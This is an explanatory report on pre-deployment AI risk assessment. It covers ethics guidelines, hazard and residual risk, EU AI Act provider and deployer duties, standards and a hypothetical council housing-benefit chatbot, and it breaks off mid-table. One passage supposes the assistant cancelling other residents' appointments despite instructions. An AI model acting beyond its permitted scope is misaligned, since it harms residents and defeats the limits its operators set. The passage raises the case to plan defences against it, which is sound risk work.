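# Assessing the risks of AI systems before deployment: hazards, test environments and residual risk alongside ethical guidelines

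## What ethical guidelines leave open and what a risk assessment adds

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of the harm an AI system could do once an organisation puts it into use. The system might sort job applications or answer questions from the public. Harm means injury or loss to people, their rights, their property or the environment. The assessors list the ways the system could lead to harm, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and report to whoever decides whether to deploy the system.

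Ethical guidelines state the values an AI system should respect, such as fairness or transparency, usually without giving tests or thresholds. Governments, companies and professional bodies have written many such guidelines.

Ethical guidelines and risk assessments both respond mainly to unintended harm. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), guidance for public bodies in the United Kingdom from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says that most developers do not want to build discriminatory or intrusive systems. It attributes unintended harm to uses the designers did not have in mind, technical problems such as bias that they had not thought through, and effects on communities that nobody had considered. If that account is right, a team can sincerely hold every value in the guidelines and still release a harmful system because it did not anticipate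 the harm.

### What the guidelines contain

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out principles for ethical AI, 88 per cent of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

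The three researchers grouped the values named in the 84 documents under eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles, including dignity and sustainability, each appeared in fewer than half.

Such a count records only whether a word or a related term appears, so it can make agreement look greater than it is. Jobin and colleagues grouped terms as different as non-discrimination, accessibility and redress under justice and fairness. Transparency also covered different demands. Some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, others the limits of the system, and others who was responsible for it or had invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while most technical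 solutions came from the private sector. The survey therefore supports only the conclusion that by 2019 the issuers shared a vocabulary but had not agreed on what it required of anyone.

Later guidelines are more practical. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), still current in 2026, is for public servants who build, buy or run AI systems. Its seven principles are transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. The government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) reports that the revised framework draws on feedback from more than 100 users across government and includes a new self-assessment tool to help projects identify their risks.

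The UK government's framework doesn't say what would count as success. On fairness, it names two possible measures. Demographic parity holds when the share of good or bad outcomes is the same for every group. Equalised odds compares how often the system correctly picks out a case, and how often it picks one out wrongly, in each group. A team may choose either measure or look for a better one, but the framework doesn't say how large a gap between groups would be too large. On safety, it says that filters, testing and monitoring can help bring the risks of generative AI down to "an acceptable level", which it leaves undefined. It also says buyers should consider asking suppliers how often a language model hallucinates, meaning that it states plausible falsehoods, but it doesn't specify what rate would be too high.

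There is a good reason to leave some of this open. The same framework has to serve a tool that flags fraudulent claims and a tool that gives people access to research grants, and no single threshold would suit both. The government suggests that equal error rates may matter most for the first and proportional access for the second. The hard part therefore falls to the project team, and the first action the framework recommends under fairness is for the team to define the term.

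In a hypothetical case, a city council plans a chat assistant to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, a payment towards rent. Everyone on the project agrees that the assistant should be fair. One manager takes this to mean that residents who write in halting English should get answers as accurate as anyone else's. A colleague is more worried about residents who cannot use the assistant because they have no internet connection. The framework supports both readings, but they require different work, and neither includes a numerical threshold for when the council has done enough.

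### Why principles fare better in medicine

Doctors have worked with a few broad principles for decades, so vagueness alone does not make principles unworkable. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI ethics with medical ethics because AI guidelines had converged on principles close to the four used in medicine: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt argues that these principles work in medicine because they have other supports, four of which AI development lacks.

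Medicine has a common aim, backed by fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to put a client's interests first. Doctor and patient both want the patient to get better, at least at a basic level. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and a company's principal duty is to its shareholders. Mittelstadt considered the objection that hospitals also have budgets to balance and that private firms develop many new therapies. He answered that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding the patient's interests, and that AI had no unified equivalent.

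Medicine also has a long professional history, and particular disasters have shaped its norms. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses of research subjects. Since 1847, the American Medical Association has revised its code into a highly detailed body of opinions on particular practices. When Mittelstadt wrote, the codes of the two large computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, were short and theoretical by comparison.

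Medicine also has proven methods for turning a principle such as "respect autonomy" into rules that ward staff can follow, including ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents. For AI, someone has to make a new value judgement at each step from principle to norm to technical requirement, and justify each one. Agreement on a principle therefore does not guarantee agreement on the requirements. Researchers had devised ways of bringing values into design, but had tried them mostly in universities. It was also hard to show with these methods how far the finished product respected those values.

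The last support is legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim and lose the licence to practise, but a member expelled from the ACM can still work as a software engineer.

Mittelstadt argued by comparing AI with medicine and did not try to measure how much each support contributes. He also granted that principles have not entirely succeeded in medicine. The differences he listed were real in 2019, but some have since changed.

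Accountability has advanced the most. The European Union now has an AI Act, though its enforcement is still a concern. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, called for effective enforcement of the Act and stronger testing of high-risk systems. Laws of this kind bind organisations but do little to create the personal professional sanctions that doctors face.

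Risk assessment methods have multiplied too. In *Achieving a Data-Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI*, Felländer, Rebane and colleagues (2022) noted complaints that existing guidelines were too abstract and built a six-phase procedure on ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. Their initial evaluation covered two case studies, and several of the team had ties to anch.AI, the company formerly called the AI Sustainability Center. The case studies show that an organisation can carry out such a procedure, but not whether it prevents harm. In *Strengthening the AI Operating Environment*, Hedin and Curtis described a general shortage of sound evidence on how well AI systems work in real settings, without which nobody can write workable norms or check whether a system meets them.

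Common aims and a professional tradition are harder to build, and AI development has no obvious counterpart to either yet. Public bodies start from a somewhat better position, since Mittelstadt allowed that a commitment to public service may be implicit in their structures. That applies to the council in the example, but may not apply to the firm that sells it the assistant.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

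Mittelstadt based part of his case on evidence about behaviour, citing an experiment on software developers and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. In the meta-analysis, the mere existence of a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them.

That experiment, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), involved 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers from the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told the control group that strong ethical standards were the backbone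 of the company's culture. They told the other group that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version of it and gave them a link to the full text.

Everyone then worked through 11 vignettes, short descriptions of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The researchers took most of these from questions programmers had posted on an online forum and adapted others from an earlier study of business students. Two resembled famous scandals. One was about taking a company's data home, as in the dispute between the self-driving car firms Waymo and Uber, and the other was about software that behaves differently when an inspector tests it, as in Volkswagen's diesel cars.

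McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups' answers on each vignette, correcting for the higher chance of a false positive when running many tests. They found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. For the students, they could check who had opened the code or stayed on the project page for at least thirty seconds. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the results.

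The study was small and could easily have missed a modest effect. On the vignette about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code (28 per cent) chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 who did not see it (44 per cent). Among professionals, the figures were 31 and 39 per cent respectively. Those gaps may well be due to chance, since the other vignettes show no consistent pattern. The researchers said that more participants might yield significant results. They also pointed out that they had measured what people said they would do, and that real dilemmas rarely come with only two choices.

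The study was also limited because its control group had heard that the company prized ethics. It therefore compared a written code with a general appeal to good conduct, and provides little evidence of how a code compares with no mention of ethics. Nobody in the study faced training, supervision or a penalty, the conditions under which the meta-analysis did find an effect. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical choices where a code was present.

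The students' answers to the diesel vignette give a small hint of what might work instead. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software. Students who did not mention it were more willing (p = 0.013; a gap this large would be rare if there were no real difference). The researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, so the students who mentioned it may simply have been more attentive. Still, a concrete story of harm is closer than a statement of values to what a risk assessor works with. In a release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill called a robust, up-to-date code "an admirable thing" and asked what else the profession could do.

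### Hazard, risk and what remains

An email spam filter can illustrate the main terms. In a hypothetical example, a hospital emails its patients 20,000 appointment notices a year, and the filter sends one in every thousand genuine messages to the junk folder.

- **Hazard:** a condition or behaviour of the system in use that can lead to harm. Here it is the filter treating a genuine notice as junk.
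- **Harm:** the injury or loss itself. A patient misses an appointment and an illness gets worse.
- **Risk:** the probability that the harm occurs, combined with its severity. The filter misplaces 20 notices a year. If 8 of those patients then miss their appointments, the probability is 8 in 20,000, or 1 in 2,500. Severity depends on the appointment, and a missed scan for suspected cancer is far worse than a missed routine check.
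- **Control:** a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. A text message the day before makes it less likely. A replacement appointment within the week makes it less severe.
- **Residual risk:** the risk that remains once controls are in place. If the text message rescues 6 of the 8 appointments, patients still miss 2 a year, or 1 in 10,000.

Writers on AI often treat hazard and risk as the same thing. Khlaaf (2023) objected to this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, using an example from language models. The hazard is that the model produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. To determine the risk, an assessor must also assign a severity (she used "critical", for harm that may injure several people) and a likelihood (she used "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10). Without those two judgements,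 an assessor cannot tell from a list of hazards which to deal with first.

Khlaaf also pointed out that, in safety engineering, a system can do everything its designers wanted and still be unsafe. She therefore treated the guideline "the system should follow human values" as a requirement, a statement of what the system is meant to do, and argued that somebody must separately ask what harm follows when the system meets it. For example, the hospital's spam filter may block 99 per cent of junk, as the contract demands, and still lose the cancer notice. Her position paper offers no trial of her approach, but the distinction does not depend on one.

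The vocabulary of risk assessment lets a guideline be restated as a claim that can be proved wrong. "The filter respects patients' wellbeing" is hard to refute, but the hospital can check whether the filter causes no more than five missed appointments a year. With 8 it fails, and with 2 it passes. The hospital has to choose the limit of five by deciding how much harm to patients it will tolerate in return for less junk mail, which no measurement can settle. That choice is a value judgement, and critics disagree about whether calculating risk helps people apply their values or displaces those values.

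### Risk assessment, risk management and impact assessment

Risk assessment is often confused with risk management. A risk assessment identifies, evaluates and reports the risks of a particular system. Risk management is an organisation's continuous process for handling all its risks, and, as Khlaaf noted, the assessment is one component of it. The hospital's estimate of 8 missed appointments is part of the assessment, while paying for the text messages, naming someone to watch the numbers and looking again next year are other parts of risk management.

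The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is aligned with the Orange Book, the government's general handbook on risk for public bodies. In an online version, the Central Digital and Data Office instructs teams to compare the severity and likelihood of each risk with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is prepared to take, before they plan a response. A project team can estimate the risk, but senior managers have to set the appetite, because without it the team has nothing to compare its estimate with.

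An impact assessment starts from the people affected and asks what the system will change for them, for better or worse. Public bodies in Britain already know two kinds. An equality impact assessment deals with effects on groups that equality law protects, such as disabled people. A data protection impact assessment deals with the use of personal data where that use is likely to put people's rights at high risk. (The law requires these in some cases.)

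The difference matters in practice when a system works as planned. The UK government gives the example of chatbots in public call centres, which might cut costs and speed up cases but also put staff out of work and leave citizens feeling powerless. A team that looked only for malfunctions would miss both harms, because a chatbot can cause them without malfunctioning. A risk assessment can cover them if the assessors define harm broadly enough, but the habit of asking "what could fail?" makes this less likely.

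A document's title doesn't reliably show which of these it contains. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) calls its twelve-section tool for government bodies an impact assessment, but the tool also includes risk questions. The agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* helps officers grade the answers on a five-level scale from insignificant to severe. The agency also tells officers to familiarise themselves with Australia's AI Ethics Principles. Officers therefore get a sense of what to look for from the principles and then have to commit to an answer in the assessment.

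### The order of work

Organisations divide the work differently, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. Define the use: what the system is for, who will use it and under what conditions.
2. Find the hazards, including those that arise when people predictably use the system in ways its provider did not intend.
3. Set limits, known as acceptance criteria, that the risk must stay under for the system to be released.
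4. Test the system in a controlled setting, where its mistakes cannot affect real people or live services.
5. Add controls for the risks that are too high.
6. Judge the residual risk against the limits.
7. Decide whether to release the system, change it or abandon it.

Teams set the limits before running the tests because a team that has a launch date to meet and has already seen 8 missed appointments will find it easy to believe that 10 is a sensible maximum.

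The team may not be able to follow the remaining steps in order, because a control can introduce a new hazard. The hospital's text message, for example, may name the clinic, and the patient may share a phone with someone who should not know about it. The team then has to go back to the second step before it can finish the sixth.

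## Deciding which systems need an assessment and who carries it out

Few organisations can take every AI system through all seven steps. A large one may have dozens of systems, most of which could do little harm. Managers therefore sort the systems first, so that those that could do more harm get more attention. They list the systems, answer a few screening questions about each one, assign it to a tier and decide which later changes will require them to review that assignment.

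### Inventory, screening and tiers

An inventory works best with one entry for each use of AI, because the possible harm depends on what people do with the output. The council in the hypothetical case might use the same language model to summarise staff meetings and to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. These uses would have separate entries because a bad answer may cost a family its rent money, a much more serious harm than an officer losing an afternoon to a bad summary.

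Purchase records don't show every use of AI. A supplier may add an AI feature to software the council already owns, and staff may paste case notes into a public chatbot without telling anyone. Whoever compiles the inventory therefore also has to ask teams how they work.

The screening questions should be short enough for a manager to answer in one sitting:

- Does the output influence a decision about someone's money, home, job, health or liberty?
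- Does a person check the output before it takes effect?
- Could someone who suffers from a mistake notice it and get it put right?
- Are children or other vulnerable people among those affected?
- How many people could one fault reach before anybody stops it?

The invented council might sort four of its uses like this:

| Use | What a mistake could do | Tier | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising staff meetings | An officer acts on a wrong note until a colleague corrects it | Low | Inventory entry and basic data rules |
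| Routing post to departments | A letter arrives some days late | Medium | Short assessment and a small test |
| Answering housing benefit questions | A resident wrongly concludes that they do not qualify and never applies | High | Full assessment |
| Flagging claims for fraud checks | An honest claimant loses income during an investigation | High | Full assessment |

The chat assistant belongs in the high tier mainly because its worst mistake, deterring a resident from making a claim, leaves the council with no record.

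A team that adds up points across the questions can put a system in the low tier even though it is dangerous in one respect, because harmless answers elsewhere keep the total down. The team can instead put a system in the high tier if any one answer is serious, though it will then spend staff time assessing some systems that did not need it. A system wrongly placed in the low tier gets no tests, and nobody may learn of the error until people complain. For questions about money, health or liberty, the stricter rule is usually worth the extra work.

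The people who answer the questions often want the project to go ahead, and a low tier saves them work. Someone outside the project should therefore recheck a sample of the low-tier entries.

A tier also applies only to the use the team described. The council should screen the assistant again if it starts filling in claim forms, covers another benefit or loses the officers who check its answers. It should also do so if people complain about a harm nobody predicted, or if the supplier switches to a new underlying model. The council is most likely to miss a model switch, because the assistant may look the same on screen.

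### How governments set the tiers

Canada uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as compulsory since 2019 for every federal project that automates a decision about people. The project team must complete it before releasing any software. The paper counts 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, on matters such as data sources, privacy, bias and whether a human can step in.

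Answers to the risk questions earn points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the project's level. Scores up to 25 per cent fall in Level I, up to 50 per cent in Level II, up to 75 per cent in Level III, and higher scores in Level IV. Under the scoring rule published with the tool, a project that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points has its risk score cut by 15 per cent. A project with a risk score of 54 per cent would then drop from Level III to Level II.

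The level determines the department's duties. In Irigoyen and colleagues' summary, Level I requires basic documentation. Level IV, for which their examples are immigration and parole decisions, requires outside peer review, open source code, plain-language explanations, a human who can override the system and yearly recertification. Departments publish their results, and the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees government administration, can suspend a project if the department ignores the questionnaire.

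The score determines the duties, so a team cannot negotiate them once it has answered the questions. But it can still slant its answers, which it gives before anyone has tested the finished system. The mitigation discount may even lower the score for controls that are only planned. Publishing the answers helps because outsiders can compare them with what the system does.

Irigoyen and colleagues describe memorandum M-24-10, in which the US Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies on AI that affects people's rights, such as decisions on jobs or benefits, or their safety. In April 2025 the Office replaced it with memorandum M-25-21, which combined the two groups into one category, "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

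M-25-21 required agencies to test such a system before deployment in a way that reflected the outcomes they expected in real use, and to plan how to reduce the risks. They also had to complete an impact assessment that included an independent review, and to keep monitoring the system afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum set no pass mark, so each agency had to decide for itself whether its test results were good enough.

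The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by lists of uses. It bans some practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For some other systems, including most chatbots, the Act requires only that users be told they are dealing with a machine.

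A list is predictable, but it can miss risks that arise in a particular setting. Irigoyen and colleagues give spam filters as an example of minimal risk, yet the hospital's filter could lose a notice about a cancer scan. Small changes in use can also move a system into a different risk category. If the council were in the EU, an assistant that only explained the benefit rules would probably need only the notice to users. But Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, so an assistant that told residents whether they qualified could count as high-risk.

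### What the AI Act requires of providers

Article 9 obliges the provider of a high-risk system, the organisation that develops it or supplies it under its own name, to run a risk management system throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four parts. The provider must:

1. identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
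2. estimate and evaluate the risks in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate further risks that come to light from monitoring after release;
4. adopt measures to address the risks found in the first part.

On a literal reading, the fourth part leaves out risks that arise only from misuse. A later paragraph closes most of that gap by requiring the provider to use design to eliminate, as far as technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated under all four parts. The provider must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

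Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but it does not define "acceptable". The overall check matters because a system with thirty hazards can pass on every one and still be too dangerous.

The provider must test the system before putting it on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose. A metric is the quantity the testers measure, such as the share of wrong answers. A probabilistic threshold limits how often a failure may occur, for example in one answer out of a hundred. The law therefore requires the provider to set these limits before seeing the results. Testing may include trials in real-world conditions.

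Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design and development or by supplying adequate technical information. The firm that sells the council its assistant can advise the council to have officers check difficult answers, but it cannot stop the council from cutting those officers' jobs.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 27* addresses part of that remaining risk by requiring certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. The duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also falls on any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part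 of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists social services and housing among the tasks that bring private organisations within the rule.

The assessment must set out:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which categories of people and groups the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information;
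- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints.

A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case or draw on one the provider has made, but it must update the information when any of these elements changes. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, on a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must design. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of the same points, the new assessment complements it.

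Unlike Article 9, Article 27 does not require residual risk to be acceptable. A council could describe a serious risk, explain how residents may complain, notify the authority and go ahead without breaching Article 27. Any requirement to stop would have to come from the council's own limits or from other law. Article 27 does require a deployer to consider the people affected and to leave a record, which others can use against the deployer.

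Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to take effect for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. The dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning the uses in Annex III;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products.

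According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before December 2027 fall under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, argues in *AI Omnibus* that the delay will encourage providers to rush non-compliant systems to market. The exception does give providers a reason to do so, though the claim is a forecast. The European Parliament and Council justified the changes by saying that late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

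### The standards that fill in the method

A harmonised standard is one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. Systems that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

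The standard meant to support Article 9 is still a draft, prEN 18228. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a process for providers in roughly this order:

1. Assign responsibilities to management and competent staff, establish criteria for acceptable risk, write a plan and open a file for the records.
2. Analyse the risks, starting from the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then finding the hazards and estimating the risk from each.
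3. Evaluate those risks.
4. Test the system according to a written plan.
5. Apply controls in order of priority, verify them and evaluate the residual risk.
6. Evaluate the overall residual risk.
7. Review the risk management.
8. Collect and review information before and after release, and act on it.

The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the organisation itself, such as lost revenue. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two providers could therefore follow the same process and release systems with very different residual risks. Anyone relying on a certificate of conformity would still need to see the provider's criteria.

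National standards bodies began their formal consultation on the draft, called the enquiry, on 7 May 2026. iTeh's catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The German public consultation ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote, with comments held over for the next version. They called this measure exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote could leave known faults in the first edition while providers are building their procedures around it.

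The process has also drawn criticism for being hard to follow from outside. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission on 27 November for more openness. Providers may prove compliance without following the standard, but many will prefer to follow it because doing so carries a legal presumption. The European Trade Union Confederation, which has contributed to the draft, therefore goes too far when it writes in CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* that all high-risk systems will need to demonstrate conformity with the standard.

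The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC, May 2025), gives guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals and societies. It is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so a council could follow it without building a system itself. It covers when to carry out an assessment, how to allocate responsibilities, how to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and who approves the result. It also includes a template and a section on benefits and harms. Following the standard does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

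A council in the EU might therefore use ISO/IEC 42005 to organise its own assessment and ask its supplier whether it follows prEN 18228.

### Who does the work

The provider knows how the system works and can change it, while the deployer knows the people it will affect and decides how staff will use it. An organisation can hold both roles. If the council commissioned an assistant and put it into service under its own name, it would also be the provider, and for a high-risk system it would take on the Article 9 duties too.

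Inside each organisation, every risk needs an owner, a named person who is accountable for it and has the money and authority to act. The head of the benefits service is the obvious owner of the risk that residents receive wrong advice. A project manager who moves to another job after launch would be a poor choice.

An independent reviewer then checks the assessment. The reviewer should have had no part in building or buying the system and should not report to anyone whose success depends on its launch. A small council may have to borrow a reviewer from another department or a neighbouring authority. The reviewer needs the test records as well as the summary, because a summary can leave out the tests that went badly.

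The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, requires a similar division of labour from developers of the most powerful models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Broadly, senior management oversees the whole process, owners manage the risks, a support function helps the owners and monitors their work, and those providing assurance check whether the arrangements are adequate. The code also requires providers to give these people staff, money, information and computing power. A council needs a much simpler arrangement, but its reviewers still need time and access to the records.

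### What a buyer can check and what it must ask

Many AI products have a longer supply chain than the words "provider" and "deployer" suggest. One company trains a general-purpose model, a second builds a housing assistant on it, and a council buys the assistant. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined such a chain with software and compliance teams at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, considering a system that uses a bought model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

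Under the AI Act, the firm that builds the recruitment system must ensure that the finished product complies. Punzi and colleagues found that the firm may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. They worked from the legal texts and a simplified scenario and left empirical evaluation for later, so their analysis shows where information can go missing but not how often it does. This lack of information matters most for closed models, whose developers keep the workings secret. Publishing a model does not solve the problem entirely, because even its developers may be unable to explain a particular output.

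A buyer can still learn a good deal about a system without seeing its source code, model or data. Under M-25-21, an agency without that access could query the service and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Querying the service directly keeps the questions from the vendor until the test begins, while handing over test data means trusting the vendor to run the test fairly.

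For the council's assistant, the division might look like this:

| Matter | What the council can check | What it must ask the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether answers to its own test questions match the benefit rules | Which tests the supplier ran, with what limits and results |
| Fairness | Whether residents who write in halting English get equally good answers | Whether earlier tests found differences between groups |
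| Training data | Very little | Where the data came from and what personal data they include |
| Known hazards | Problems that appear in its own tests | Past incidents, known weaknesses and residual risks |
| Human oversight | Whether officers have time to check answers and do so | What they need to know to recognise a bad answer |
| Updates | Whether old test questions still get correct answers | Which model the assistant uses, and notice before it changes |

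The council is often better placed than the supplier to judge a system's accuracy in its own setting, since it knows the local rules and the questions residents ask. But a test from outside covers only the questions the testers thought to include. A good score may also mislead if the model saw similar questions and answers during training, which the council usually cannot find out.

The council should make its requests before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of a new model early enough for the council to repeat its tests before the change goes live, and to report serious faults that other customers find.

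Some suppliers will refuse to answer, and others may not know because the model's developer has not told them. The council should record each missing answer as an open risk and make someone responsible for it. It can then restrict the assistant to questions whose answers officers can easily verify, have a person check the rest, or buy from another supplier.

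## Describing the intended use and finding its hazards

A full assessment begins with a written description of how people will use the system, because the possible harm depends on what they do with its output. The team then works through that description looking for hazards.

### Writing a description precise enough to assess

In this invented example, the council's assistant is built on a purchased language model. It answers questions about housing benefit and books appointments with benefits officers. The council expects 40,000 conversations a month.

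A project proposal might call this "an AI assistant that makes housing benefit easier to access". An assessor needs something closer to this:

| Element | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain the council's published housing benefit rules and book appointments with officers |
| Users | Residents, and relatives or advisers writing for them. Many are anxious about rent, and some write in halting English |
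| People affected | Users, their families, landlords waiting for rent, and officers who see residents after a chat |
| Inputs | Typed messages, with no uploaded documents |
| Tools and permissions | Can search the council's benefit pages and look up, make, move or cancel appointments. Cannot open or change a claim |
| Operating conditions | Open day and night. Officers can take over a conversation during office hours only |
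| Outside the intended purpose | Deciding claims, advising on other benefits, legal advice about eviction |
| Foreseeable misuse | Treating an answer as the council's decision, pasting in medical letters, looking up another person's appointment |

The description of the intended purpose should be detailed enough that two assessors who read the same conversation separately, with only the description to guide them, would agree on whether the conversation falls within that purpose.

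The people affected by the system need their own entry because many of them, such as a child whose family loses its rent money, never use it. The UK government's 2026 toolkit has separate questions about the intended users and the people affected by the output.

The entry on permissions should cover everything the assistant can do, including things its instructions forbid. Suppose its account in the booking system can cancel any resident's appointment, but the supplier has instructed it to cancel only the user's own. The council still has to assess the cancellation of another resident's appointment as a hazard, because a language model does not always follow its instructions.

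Most foreseeable misuse is ordinary behaviour, such as a resident taking an informal answer as the council's decision. Other systems can also cause misuse, for example if a commercial advice website passes its visitors' questions to the assistant and republishes the answers.

The supplier may already have written part of the description. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by staff at the software company Red Hat, recommends that providers publish a "system card" stating the system's operating limits and which uses are out of scope or prohibited. The council can compare such a card with its own description and find problems before any testing, for example if the card covers only office hours with a human on call but the council plans to run the assistant all night.

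### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which the system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general.

She argued in 2023 that most assessments of algorithms measured general properties without stating the conditions of use. She considered this approach "intractable" for a general-purpose model, because the model has so many possible applications, each with its own risks. She compared it with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for a generic vehicle. She concluded that a model intended for many fields needs a separate risk assessment for each use.

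Khlaaf divided the domain into five categories, which assessors go through in combination:

- **Application:** the field in which people use the system, such as health or government.
- **Users and agents:** everyone with a part in the system, including the people whose data it uses and the staff who check its output.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which a problem enters or spreads, such as the training data or the user interface.
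- **Protected characteristics:** attributes such as age, disability, language and race.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, including data, money and staff.

In one of her sample entries, the application is health and the vector is the training data for a skin cancer classifier. The hazard is that the data under-represent some groups, the trigger is the use of the classifier on darker skin, and the effect is a higher chance of missing a cancer. Without the trigger, the entry would record only that the data were unbalanced, which might or might not matter.

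She also wanted the description to specify what any human in the process is there to do. "A human is in the loop" could mean that the council's officers correct wrong answers, reassure upset residents or simply take the blame when something goes wrong.

Khlaaf is right that an assessor needs a domain to estimate the probability and severity of harm in use, but her claim is too strong if it covers every kind of test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists tests for specific dangerous capabilities among the ways to identify risks, and a developer can learn something from these before anyone has chosen a use. But the council cannot learn from such a test how likely a resident is to lose money, or how much the loss would matter.

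The idea also fits a chat assistant less well than a car, because engineers can fit a car with sensors that detect heavy rain, but users can type anything into an assistant's text box. A resident can start by asking to move an appointment and, two messages later, mention that bailiffs are coming on Thursday. The council also has to describe what the assistant should do when a conversation leaves the assistant's domain, and treat failing to notice the change as a hazard.

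### Six ways of looking for hazards

Once the description exists, the team can search it in several ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question list | The description and the team's knowledge | Answers that point to possible hazards | Anything the list's writers did not foresee |
| Past incidents | Records of failures elsewhere | Real cases that could recur | Slow harms and harms nobody reported |
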